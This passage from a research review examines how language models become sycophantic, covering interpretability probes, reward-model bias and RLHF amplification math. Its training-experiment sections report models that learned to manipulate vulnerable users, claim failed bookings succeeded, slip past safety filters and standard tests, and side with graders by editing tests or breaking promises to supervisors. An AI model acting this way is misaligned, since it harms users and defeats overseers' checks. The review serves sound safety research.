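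Both kinds of agreement had started above 90 percent, and Buchan concludes that the direction does more than push uniformly toward disagreement. A uniform push could still explain much of the difference. As in the measurements by Yao and colleagues, the same push can reverse a model's slight preference for one answer but leave a strong preference in place, and a model that agrees with two statements in nearly every trial can favor agreement much more strongly for one than for the other. Buchan acknowledges that agreeing with both sides may indicate shallow agreement rather than sycophancy.

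Steering a model with persona vectors can also change how sycophantic it is. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors that other researchers had extracted from models playing a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, without using examples of sycophancy. On philosophy questions where the user stated an opinion, the three vectors had on average 68 percent of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 percent in Qwen 3 32B. Yet they were nearly orthogonal to the sycophancy vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17.

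In a small check, Qwen steered toward the skeptic or the judge still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims, so it had not simply started contradicting everything. But random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, and the three roles and the purpose-built vector beat the average random vector by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. Some of the reduction in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the network in any direction. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect.

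There is some evidence for a general tendency to comply. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pressure from a single user with pressure from a group. Both shifted the activations of three models in similar directions, and stronger pressure shifted them further. A direction common to both kinds of pressure is unlikely to encode only what the user believes.

Researchers do not always find a usable direction. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, searched for a direction that would predict whether a model was about to give up a correct answer under pushback. Their pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B found one that ranked 81 percent of pairs correctly, where chance is 50 percent. But the pilot had only 52 examples of 1,536 numbers each, few enough that a direction can separate almost any two groups. The score fell to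 53 percent on held-out questions. With more data, the best held-out scores were 58 percent for Qwen and 55 percent for Llama 3.2 1B.

The same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back at all, although differences in prompt length and format would have made this easier. At the position Aamir and Bin Adil examined, the models therefore carried a clear signal that the user had objected, but little linear signal of whether they would give in. Both models are very small, and that second signal could lie elsewhere, such as in individual attention heads.

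### Separate kinds of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* gives evidence that sycophantic agreement and flattery don't come from a single representation of what the user wants to hear. The paper computed separate difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, using arithmetic problems and simple facts. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

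In these examples, sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true. A model that represents the truth of a statement would therefore have separate directions for them even if it had no user model. In a stronger test, steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by about 17 percentage points on average across layers, and changed no other behavior by more than about 1 point.

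The model's agreement rates before steering made part of this result almost inevitable. It accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. A direction that made it accept whatever the user said would have raised agreement with false claims, but it could not have raised agreement with true ones, which was already at its maximum. Likewise, steering away from genuine agreement could barely reduce sycophantic agreement, which was near zero to begin with.

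A harder set of questions, on which the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8 percent of its outputs before steering, left more room for change. Steering changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behavior. For longer conversations where users only presupposed something false, the researchers built new directions from labeled replies. The direction for sycophantic agreement made the model give way about a quarter of a turn earlier, while the one for genuine agreement hardly changed the timing, so the two kinds of agreement also seem partly separable when steering. Praise looks separate too, at least in the two Qwen models tested, where its direction changed agreement by less than half a percentage point on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the praise direction changed agreement by about 8 points, compared with 39 for praise.

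Models may also represent agreement about facts separately from agreement about opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared conversations in which a model dropped its correction of a false claim with conversations in which it dropped a neutral stance and endorsed the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for the two behaviors were very similar (0.84), and each controlled the other behavior about as well as its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was -0.11. Llama's opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, compared with 19 for the factual direction. The factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, compared with 11 for the opinion direction.

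Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the finished reply, so their directions may partly encode the wording of a concession. The difference between the models still matters for the updating account. Llama's pattern would be expected if a model treats a user's factual claims as evidence but goes along with opinions for another reason. Gemma's pattern fits a single tendency to give way.

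Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, extended the comparison to seven misleading cues, including an answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact, wrongly labeled worked examples, and an invented earlier answer in the assistant's own voice. For each cue, they took the average activations when the model gave in and subtracted the average when it resisted. Because both groups contained the cue, the resulting direction reflects more than the cue's presence. It could still reflect the model's uncertainty about the question, since a model is likely to give in more often when it is unsure.

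In Qwen2.5 7B, the directions for four of the cues, including the user's suggestion, were very similar (0.72 to 0.85). In Llama 3.1 8B, the same four directions were no more alike than those for other cues, but their effects overlapped more than their similarity would suggest. When Gupta and colleagues used one cue's direction to correct errors caused by another cue in Llama, they recovered 22 percent of the correct answers on average, compared with 29 percent using the direction for the cue that caused the errors and under 1 percent using a random direction. This fits the pruning results of Shapira and colleagues, who found that yielding to users and following reliable sources share a component but are not identical.

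The user's suggestion and the assistant's invented earlier answer had clearly different directions in all five model families, with similarities from -0.25 to 0.40. Both cues put a wrong answer into the conversation, so a model that repeated any answer it had read should have treated them alike. The difference is some evidence that the source of a suggestion affects these models' internal representations. It doesn't show that the models represent the user, because the two cues also differ in format and position.

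Most of this susceptibility appeared after pretraining. The share of known answers that OLMo-2 gave up rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and the directions changed little afterward. Unlike the other cues, the user's suggestion left a clear trace in base models too. That agrees with the finding that many of Llama's opinion heads were already active before it was trained as an assistant.

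### One weight matrix or many directions

Noël's *Belief Without Justification* (ICML 2026) gives a much simpler picture. A weight matrix turns one list of activations into another and amplifies some directions more than others. In ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël found that sycophancy depended on the directions that a single matrix amplified most. Shrinking these directions reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and amplifying them further raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts. The edit failed in the remaining model, Mistral 7B, as Noël had predicted from the structure of its weights, in which the behavior was more spread out.

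Other studies found more redundancy in how models produce sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding directions for several modes of sycophancy to a neutral run reproduced most of the corresponding behavior, with scores of 0.98 and 0.86 for two of the modes. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed the behavior by less than 7 percent, so the model had other ways to produce it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that a few attention heads were enough to produce sycophancy in four models, but that many layers contributed to it in Qwen2.5-72B, which is far larger than any model in Noël's set.

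These results conflict less than they seem to. Sycophantic agreement and other kinds of deference could have separate directions in most layers and still depend on one matrix, so that editing it stops both. But stopping the behavior doesn't show what the matrix represents. To provide evidence of a user model, the edit would have to weaken the effect of a user's claim without weakening the effect of a textbook's claim.

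### Steering assumptions about the user

Cheng and colleagues started with models' assumptions about the user rather than with agreement. They had models score these assumptions from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. Five came from a psychological classification of the support people seek: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and guidance, and practical help. The other four were whether the user was seeking validation, seeking objectivity, right, and more knowledgeable about the situation than the model. The researchers expected information, practical help and objectivity to lower sycophancy and the other six to raise it.

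They then trained 63 linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, averaged over the user's prompt. Each probe covered one of the nine dimensions for one of seven pairings between a model that supplied the scores and a model that supplied the activations. On average, the probes explained 64 percent of the variation in scores for the 70B model and 50 percent for the 8B model. Emotional support was the easiest to predict, at 91 and 77 percent.

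A probe could do well just by distinguishing prompts about breakups from trivia questions. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on personal-advice questions alone, and these worked almost as well on the other data. They also added sentences such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or its negation to the same prompts. The outputs of all but two probes shifted significantly in the expected direction, though the probes may have responded partly to the added words.

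The researchers steered the model along each probe's direction at strengths from -4 to 4 and measured three kinds of social sycophancy on a five-point scale: validating the user's feelings, giving indirect advice, and accepting the user's framing. Steering toward the assumptions they expected to raise sycophancy made the replies more validating and less direct. Steering toward information and practical help made the replies less validating and slightly more willing to challenge the framing.

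Assumption steering also reduced the overall quality of replies less than steering against sycophancy directly, as scored by a separate reward model. For similar reductions in sycophancy, the scores fell by at most about 10 percent with the assumption probes, compared with more than 50 percent with probes trained on labels of sycophancy itself. When Cheng and colleagues trained the assumption probes only on advice questions, the largest loss rose to about 25 percent. They take the comparison to suggest that assumptions about the user are an intermediate step in producing sycophantic replies.

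If so, these models have a user model and use it when giving personal advice. But the researchers warn that the directions may work through some other, unidentified variable, or may capture features of language that correlate with the assumptions. This warning applies especially to emotional support, because the validation scale counts phrases of sympathy and understanding. A direction for a warm tone would therefore raise the score even if it represented no assumption about what the user needs.

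The steered models were also asked to state their assumptions again. If steering had changed an assumption, the model's stated score should have moved with it. The score moved this way for 17 of 27 probes in the 70B model and 15 of 36 in the 8B model.

Steering a model to assume that the user wanted an objective answer made its advice less direct and was associated with more sycophancy on factual questions, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues expected. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. This could plausibly explain the change in style, but it implies that the direction does not act simply as an assumption about what the user wants.

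The dimension closest to the user's belief is whether the user is right. Steering toward it made replies consistently more validating with two of the seven probes and had no reliable effect on validation with the other five. Acceptance of the user's framing, the most relevant measure, rose significantly with three probes and fell significantly with none. The researchers suggest that the effects on factual errors were weak because a change in assumptions cannot supply knowledge a model lacks, and because their automatic scoring of factual answers introduced errors.

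They also applied the nine dimensions to eight real transcripts, each more than 500 exchanges long, from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in delusional conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 70B all gave higher scores to the assumptions linked to sycophancy than to the others. In GPT-4o and Gemini, those scores rose as the conversations went on. In Llama, both groups of scores fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

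In 180 simulated conversations, all three models increasingly assumed that the user needed emotional support, companionship and belonging, but their assumption that the user was seeking validation did not increase. A model's assumptions about a user can therefore change during a long conversation. The transcripts do not show that these changes caused harm, and the changes may have been accurate, since people in distress may seek more support over time.

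### What people expect from an assistant

Cheng and colleagues propose that models assume so many people want validation because they learned from conversations between humans, in which people often do. They showed participants questions that hint at a wish for reassurance, such as whether an email sounds okay. Participants chose emotional support or reassurance over information 94 percent of the time when asked what the writer was seeking, and 58 percent of the time when asked what they would expect if they put the same question to an AI system. For posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the figures were 68 and 54 percent. The models' average scores for validation-seeking were above 0.72.

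On this explanation, the model's representation of the user is wrong, and it need not have been rewarded for exploiting anyone. The evidence is weaker than the first pair of figures suggests, because the two groups' questions differed in more than the audience. One group judged what a writer was seeking, and the other judged what they themselves would expect to receive. In a second experiment, both groups judged the writer's intent, and the results again showed that people expect AI users to want more information and practical help. Still, more than half of the answers about AI favored emotional support or reassurance, so a model's assumption that a user wants validation is often right.

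The explanation also fits personal advice much better than the switch to B. When users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the models' average score for the user being right was 0.25, compared with 0.78 when users suggested the correct answer. Their average score for the user wanting an objective answer was 0.85. At least when asked, the models could therefore identify users who suggested wrong answers as probably mistaken and wanting an objective answer. These averages include prompts that the models answered correctly, so they do not show what a model assumed when it accepted the wrong answer. But if the scores were similar in those cases, a mistaken assumption about what the user wanted could not explain the error.

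## Training experiments: when approval depends on the user's beliefs

A finished model's answers and activations are poor evidence of what its training rewarded. Researchers can learn more by examining the rewards, or by training a model and comparing it with its earlier versions.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma and colleagues' regression used 23 features to predict which response people would choose, and it was correct on 71.3 percent of held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72 percent, so the features captured most of what such a model could learn. But people were also more likely to choose truthful responses, and the regression doesn't show whether they choose truth or agreement with the user when the two conflict.

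Sharma and colleagues tested such conflicts with 266 misconceptions, including the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This figure overstates the model's preference for agreement, because a bare correction could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", while the agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing reply 45 percent of the time.

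Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who had voiced the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. The experiment can't show whether a worker who chose the agreeing reply already shared the misconception, which would be evidence about the use route, or whether the reply persuaded them, which would be evidence about the influence route.

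Optimizing replies for the Claude 2 reward model's score had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one with the highest score. This lowered sycophancy on factual questions and on misattributed poems, but by less than when they added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of the reward model's input. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. All the forms of sycophancy they measured were present before reinforcement learning began, and a reward that strongly penalized them should have trained them out.

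### How optimization amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward of this kind makes a model more sycophantic. They treat preference training as a trade-off between raising the average reward and staying close to the starting model. If r(y) is the reward for a reply y and β is the strength of the optimization, the optimal model gives each reply the probability

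π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

where π₀(y) is its probability in the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, training only reweights replies that the starting model could already give.

Now take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the starting probability of agreement, and let m_A and m_C be the average values of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting replies. Adding up the formula over each group gives

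P(agree after training) = p · m_A / [p · m_A + (1 − p) · m_C]

so agreement becomes more likely exactly when m_A is larger than m_C. If the starting model never agrees, p is zero and training has nothing to amplify.

Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, and that all agreeing replies get one reward and all corrections get another. Raters comparing one of each choose the agreeing reply 56 percent of the time, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. A standard reward model represents this preference as a difference in reward of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.24β). The table gives the percentage of replies that agree after training, both in this case and in one where raters choose the correction 56 percent of the time.

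| Optimization strength β | Raters choose agreement 56% of the time | Raters choose agreement 44% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 9 |
| 10 | 74 | 2 |

Training can therefore turn a modest bias toward sycophancy in the raters into a large one in the model. If the raters are biased against sycophancy instead, the same amount of training nearly eliminates it.

When rewards vary within each group, whether optimization raises or lowers agreement can also depend on β. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimization favors agreement, which rises from 20 to 20.6 percent at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the corrections that score 5 gain so much weight that agreement falls to 4 percent. Picking the best of N replies works similarly, since it favors whichever kind of reply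 is more common among the highest scores. This may be why best-of-N selection reduced some forms of sycophancy in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace the difference in reward back to the raters. Under weak optimization, training increases agreement if the log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing reply to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. This can fail even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. If they prefer the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine tenths of the pairs and 1 percent of the time in the rest, they choose agreement in 54 percent of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about -0.09 and training reduces agreement. The result assumes that the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly. If it can't, the raters' bias must be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors for training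 to increase agreement.

They tested three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, for a bias toward agreement, using prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or questioned the model's answer. For each prompt, another model wrote 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections. The reward models favored corrections on most prompts, but agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent. Selecting the highest-reward reply out of N made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward favored it and less common on the others. The agreeing replies and the corrections were written under different system instructions, so differences in style may explain part of the gap in reward.

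All of this concerns the use route, because the reward depends on whether a reply matches a belief already in the prompt, and nobody's belief changes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that raters might favor such a match because agreement seems supportive or because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also rates the reply, since that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but it is relevant to any assistant that learns from its users' ratings, including GPT-4o, whose 2025 update is a real-world case of sycophancy.

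They also derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents amplification. It subtracts a penalty from every reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m_A / m_C)}

In the invented case with raters who favor agreement, a λ of 0.24 cancels the difference in reward, so agreement stays at 20 percent. The penalty gives the user's belief only limited protection, because the starting model's sycophancy remains. It also requires a detector for agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved that the correction is minimal but did not train a model with it.

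### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training amplifies existing sycophancy, the starting model matters, but the reports about it, which Yao and colleagues survey, conflict. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that preference training neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the behavior in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models, the models were at most very slightly sycophantic. Reports also conflict about how models respond to pushback. Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half their answers when simply challenged, whereas Blank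 and colleagues (2026) found that yielding grew mainly during preference training.

Yao and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to counting changed answers, since whether a model changes its answer depends on how strongly it favored that answer at first as well as on the user's pressure. When they compared answers that models held equally firmly, every assistant-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model when the user objected without giving a reason. The base models already moved further toward a professor's claim than toward an unreliable source's.

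*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. The three tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal, how often it sides with the opinions in a user's self-description, and how often, when asked for advice, it validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts the user's framing. The table averages the percentages over the three models.

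| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Accommodates the user when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase came after preference training, so that stage did not cause it. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 percent during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are rewards for answers that a program can check.

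Different rebuttals may explain why the high rate at which base models abandoned correct answers seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. Many of the rebuttals in *Don't Blame The Preferences* offered a justification or a citation, and a base model that follows claims in its prompt would yield to these even if it ignored a bare objection. The jump on advice is also hard to interpret, because fine-tuning teaches a model the sympathetic, hedged style of an assistant, and a test that counts validation and indirectness will detect that style whether or not the model takes account of the user's beliefs.

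The paper also scored the training data by how strongly each dataset activated a sycophancy direction. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. The direction came from pairs of prompts that differed only in the final answer letter, so it may reveal little about what makes ordinary prose sycophantic. Supervised data can also pass on the effects of preference training if the example replies come from an assistant that has already had it.

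Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, give another reason to think that training for approval isn't the only cause of sycophancy. They trained models to be warmer, and sycophancy rose even though nothing in the training rewarded agreement. People who write warmly may also agree more, so a model that learns their tone could also learn to agree.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning don't score a model on anyone's approval. But if the replies in the data tend to agree with the person asking, a model predicts the next word better when it uses that person's belief. Training then leaves the belief unprotected from use, even though no rater has judged an answer. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in Llama's base model fit this account.

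### Exploiting the users who allow it

The strongest evidence that training can make a model exploit particular users comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, they trained Llama toward the highest-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth, then collected new conversations.

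They built four environments with about 128,000 different opening situations. Two of them mainly test the use route and two the influence route.

| Environment | What earned approval | What the model learned to do | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit that the user wants to continue | Encourage the habit and stop mentioning its consequences | Use |
| Politics | Agreement with views implied by the user's question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Use |
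| Booking | A booking that seems to have gone through | Claim that a failed booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it | Influence |
| Advice | A good experience after the user tries something risky | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it | Influence |

The politics environment is closest to ordinary sycophancy. Users did not state their politics, so the model had to infer them from questions such as whether schools should return to handwriting and mental arithmetic. The model already agreed with users at a high rate before training, and the rate rose further. In the booking environment, the user starts with no false belief, but the model's tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and the model gains approval by making the user believe the trip is booked. This is an example of the control incentive from causal theory in a trained language model, although the user is another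 language model and the "belief" exists only in its text.

In the first round of experiments, all users rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy environment more realistic by having only some users approve when the model encouraged their harmful habits, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage those habits in them and to behave properly with almost everyone else.

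The trained model could tell vulnerable users from others because each conversation opened with a short profile, like the notes that a chatbot with a memory might keep. Williams and colleagues had another model write the profiles, asking for users who were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, or who could make their own decisions. One vulnerable user was an IT manager who wanted to quit smoking and tended "to follow suggestions without questioning". When given two nearly identical profiles that differed in these traits, the trained model encouraged one user and advised the other responsibly. The researchers report that the exact cue does not matter, and that the effect persists when the profiles do not describe anyone as gullible.

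The model's answer changes when only the user's traits change, which is direct evidence that it uses information about the user. The training explains why. An assistant that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of the 98 percent, and one that encouraged nobody would lose the approval of the 2 percent, so selective behavior earns the most approval. The experiment is good evidence for the fourth claim, that training can reward a model for using what it infers about a user. It is weaker evidence about internal representation, because Williams and colleagues did not look at activations. They compare the behavior to a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger in the input. A model could respond to phrases that signal dependence without a more general picture of the person.

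The model also selects its victims by their readiness to approve of certain replies, which is not a belief about the world. The equivalent in ordinary sycophancy would be a model that says B to users who punish correction and C to users who welcome it, even though both groups believe B.

Experiments with simulated users cannot establish how many real people would reward an assistant for encouraging a harmful habit, or how easily a model could recognize them. The researchers specified both the user's profile and how that user would rate responses, so the cue was probably more reliable than any in a real conversation. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, whereas real users may later regret what they approved of or stop trusting the assistant. Simulations are particularly weak evidence about influence, because a program playing someone who decides to gamble has not been persuaded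 of anything. Williams and colleagues also call the feedback in the advice environment unrealistic. The experiments do show that this training method produces a model that identifies and exploits a small group of susceptible users when such a group exists.

### Safeguards and tests that missed the behavior

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy environment, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data.

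The other was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the therapy and politics environments, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking environment, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to discourage users from taking the trip, which the filter was much less likely to catch.

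Standard tests mostly missed the problem as well. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a toxicity test. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behavior. A test that uses the same kind of user throughout will miss a model that treats one user in fifty differently, and tests of agreement aren't designed to detect a false report about a booking.

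When the researchers let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the user's well-being, and rarely gave a plainly harmful motive. Reinforcement had shaped the replies and then, apparently, the reasons the model gave for them. The scratchpad reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply, so it doesn't settle whether the model was trying to manipulate anyone.

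The harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version. All of these models are small and old by current standards. A stronger model would probably be better at recognizing both vulnerable users and harmful requests, so it is hard to predict from this experiment whether the same training would affect it more or less.

### Convincing human raters

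Wen and colleagues (2024) worked with real people instead of simulated ones in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Williams and colleagues describe this concurrent study as evidence that preference training can make models better at misleading raters about factual and coding questions. The models had learned to "convince humans that they are correct even when they are wrong", and people approved of more wrong answers after training.

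This is evidence about the influence route, because the rater has no prior belief for the model to match. A person who cannot tell whether a program works reads the model's answer, comes to believe that the program works, and approves. The model gets the reward because the person's belief changed. As with the human simulator described by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, the highest-scoring answers are those a person would judge correct.

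The model can do this without information about any individual. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But when the annotator also writes the conversation, their messages reveal something about them. This is always the case for users who rate their own chats. Of the two studies, one found that real people approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained, and the other found that a model in simulation learned to treat vulnerable users differently. Neither study followed people afterward to see whether a false belief lasted.

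### Pleasing the user or the grader

In these experiments, the person whose belief matters is usually also the source of the reward, or a close substitute for it, so a model that learns to please users would behave the same way as one that learns to please whatever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two in much larger models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

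Their method is to give a model false beliefs about who wants what. They write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a world in which OpenAI's automated graders reward one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses a certain style, the measure is

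R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons they use the difference in log-odds, so that styles with different starting rates count equally.) The opposition is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. In early trials, models did make that kind of inference.

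They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader over users more than the earlier ones did, though the trend was clear on only some tests. Their choices changed much less when users conflicted with OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

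Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and 9 percent of the time if they had described the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

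Training on exploitable tests strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by editing the tests. When the grader and users disagreed about one coding style, the original model favored the grader by 29 percentage points, and the retrained version did so by 83. In Kimi K2.5, the same gap rose only from 0 to 7 points.

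These results don't test either route for a user's belief, because no user in the experiments held a view that the model could echo or change. The "users" in the documents were programmers worldwide, not the person in the conversation. But the results do show a model using its beliefs about the source of its reward, and doing so more as training continues. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. Nobody has found an equally direct link between reward and a representation of a user's belief.

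A model that mainly tracks its grader should defer to users only where it expects the grader to reward deference. Yet in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's audience experiment, the user's false belief shifted the answers even though the prompts said that only correctness counted. A model that sought reward and believed the instruction should have ignored the user whenever it knew the answer, so factual sycophancy in those models looks more like a habit than a calculation about reward. This argument is not conclusive, because Højmark and colleagues warn that capable models may treat a stated scoring rule as a test and disregard it. Their study used documents for that reason.

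Their method could be used to test sycophancy directly. One copy of a model would learn from documents that graders reward agreeing with mistaken users, and another copy would learn that graders reward correcting them. If the two copies then agreed with users equally often, the model's sycophancy would not depend on the reward it expects. A large difference would mean that the model defers to users partly because it expects deference to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues' results give a reason to run the experiment separately for chat and for coding. They expect that the same model may follow simple habits of pleasing users in conversation and reason about its grader only in tasks that resemble its training.

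## Real users: remembered context and changed beliefs

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the user's view into a prompt or a profile. Real users often leave their views unstated, and they can change their minds. Studies of real people can therefore test whether models pick up views that researchers didn't supply, and whether agreeable answers change what users believe.

### Advice after two weeks of conversation

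For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 US college students spend two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's questions in one continuous conversation. The students asked an average of 90 questions each, and their conversations reached an average of 34,416 tokens. Seventeen students were liberal or very liberal, eleven were conservative or very conservative, and ten were moderate.

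The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be at fault. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's real conversation, and with a memory profile that summarized the student in at most 20 sentences. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

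| Model | No context | With real conversation | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

These increases are weak evidence that the models exploited what they had learned about each student. The prompt that supplied the memory profile also told the model to base its reply on the user's personality, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the profile's content. A model's agreement did not depend significantly on how accurately it could describe the student's personality. Long conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable,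 because it produced gibberish when given 38 percent of the real conversations and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

Two studies with artificial test data also found that memory increases sycophancy. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), memory systems made models more sycophantic than the plain chat history did, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. That step drops most of the conversation but keeps facts about the user, which may make those facts more prominent. *PersistBench* (2026) found that removing memories greatly reduced sycophancy, though about 30 percent of replies still failed its test. The model that judged the replies could see the memories even when the tested model could not, so it may have counted some chance agreement with a stored belief as sycophancy.

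### Mirroring political views

The political part of the students' study is better evidence that models infer users' beliefs. For each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could implement. The models answered with and without the student's conversation in context. The students saw both answers in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own views.

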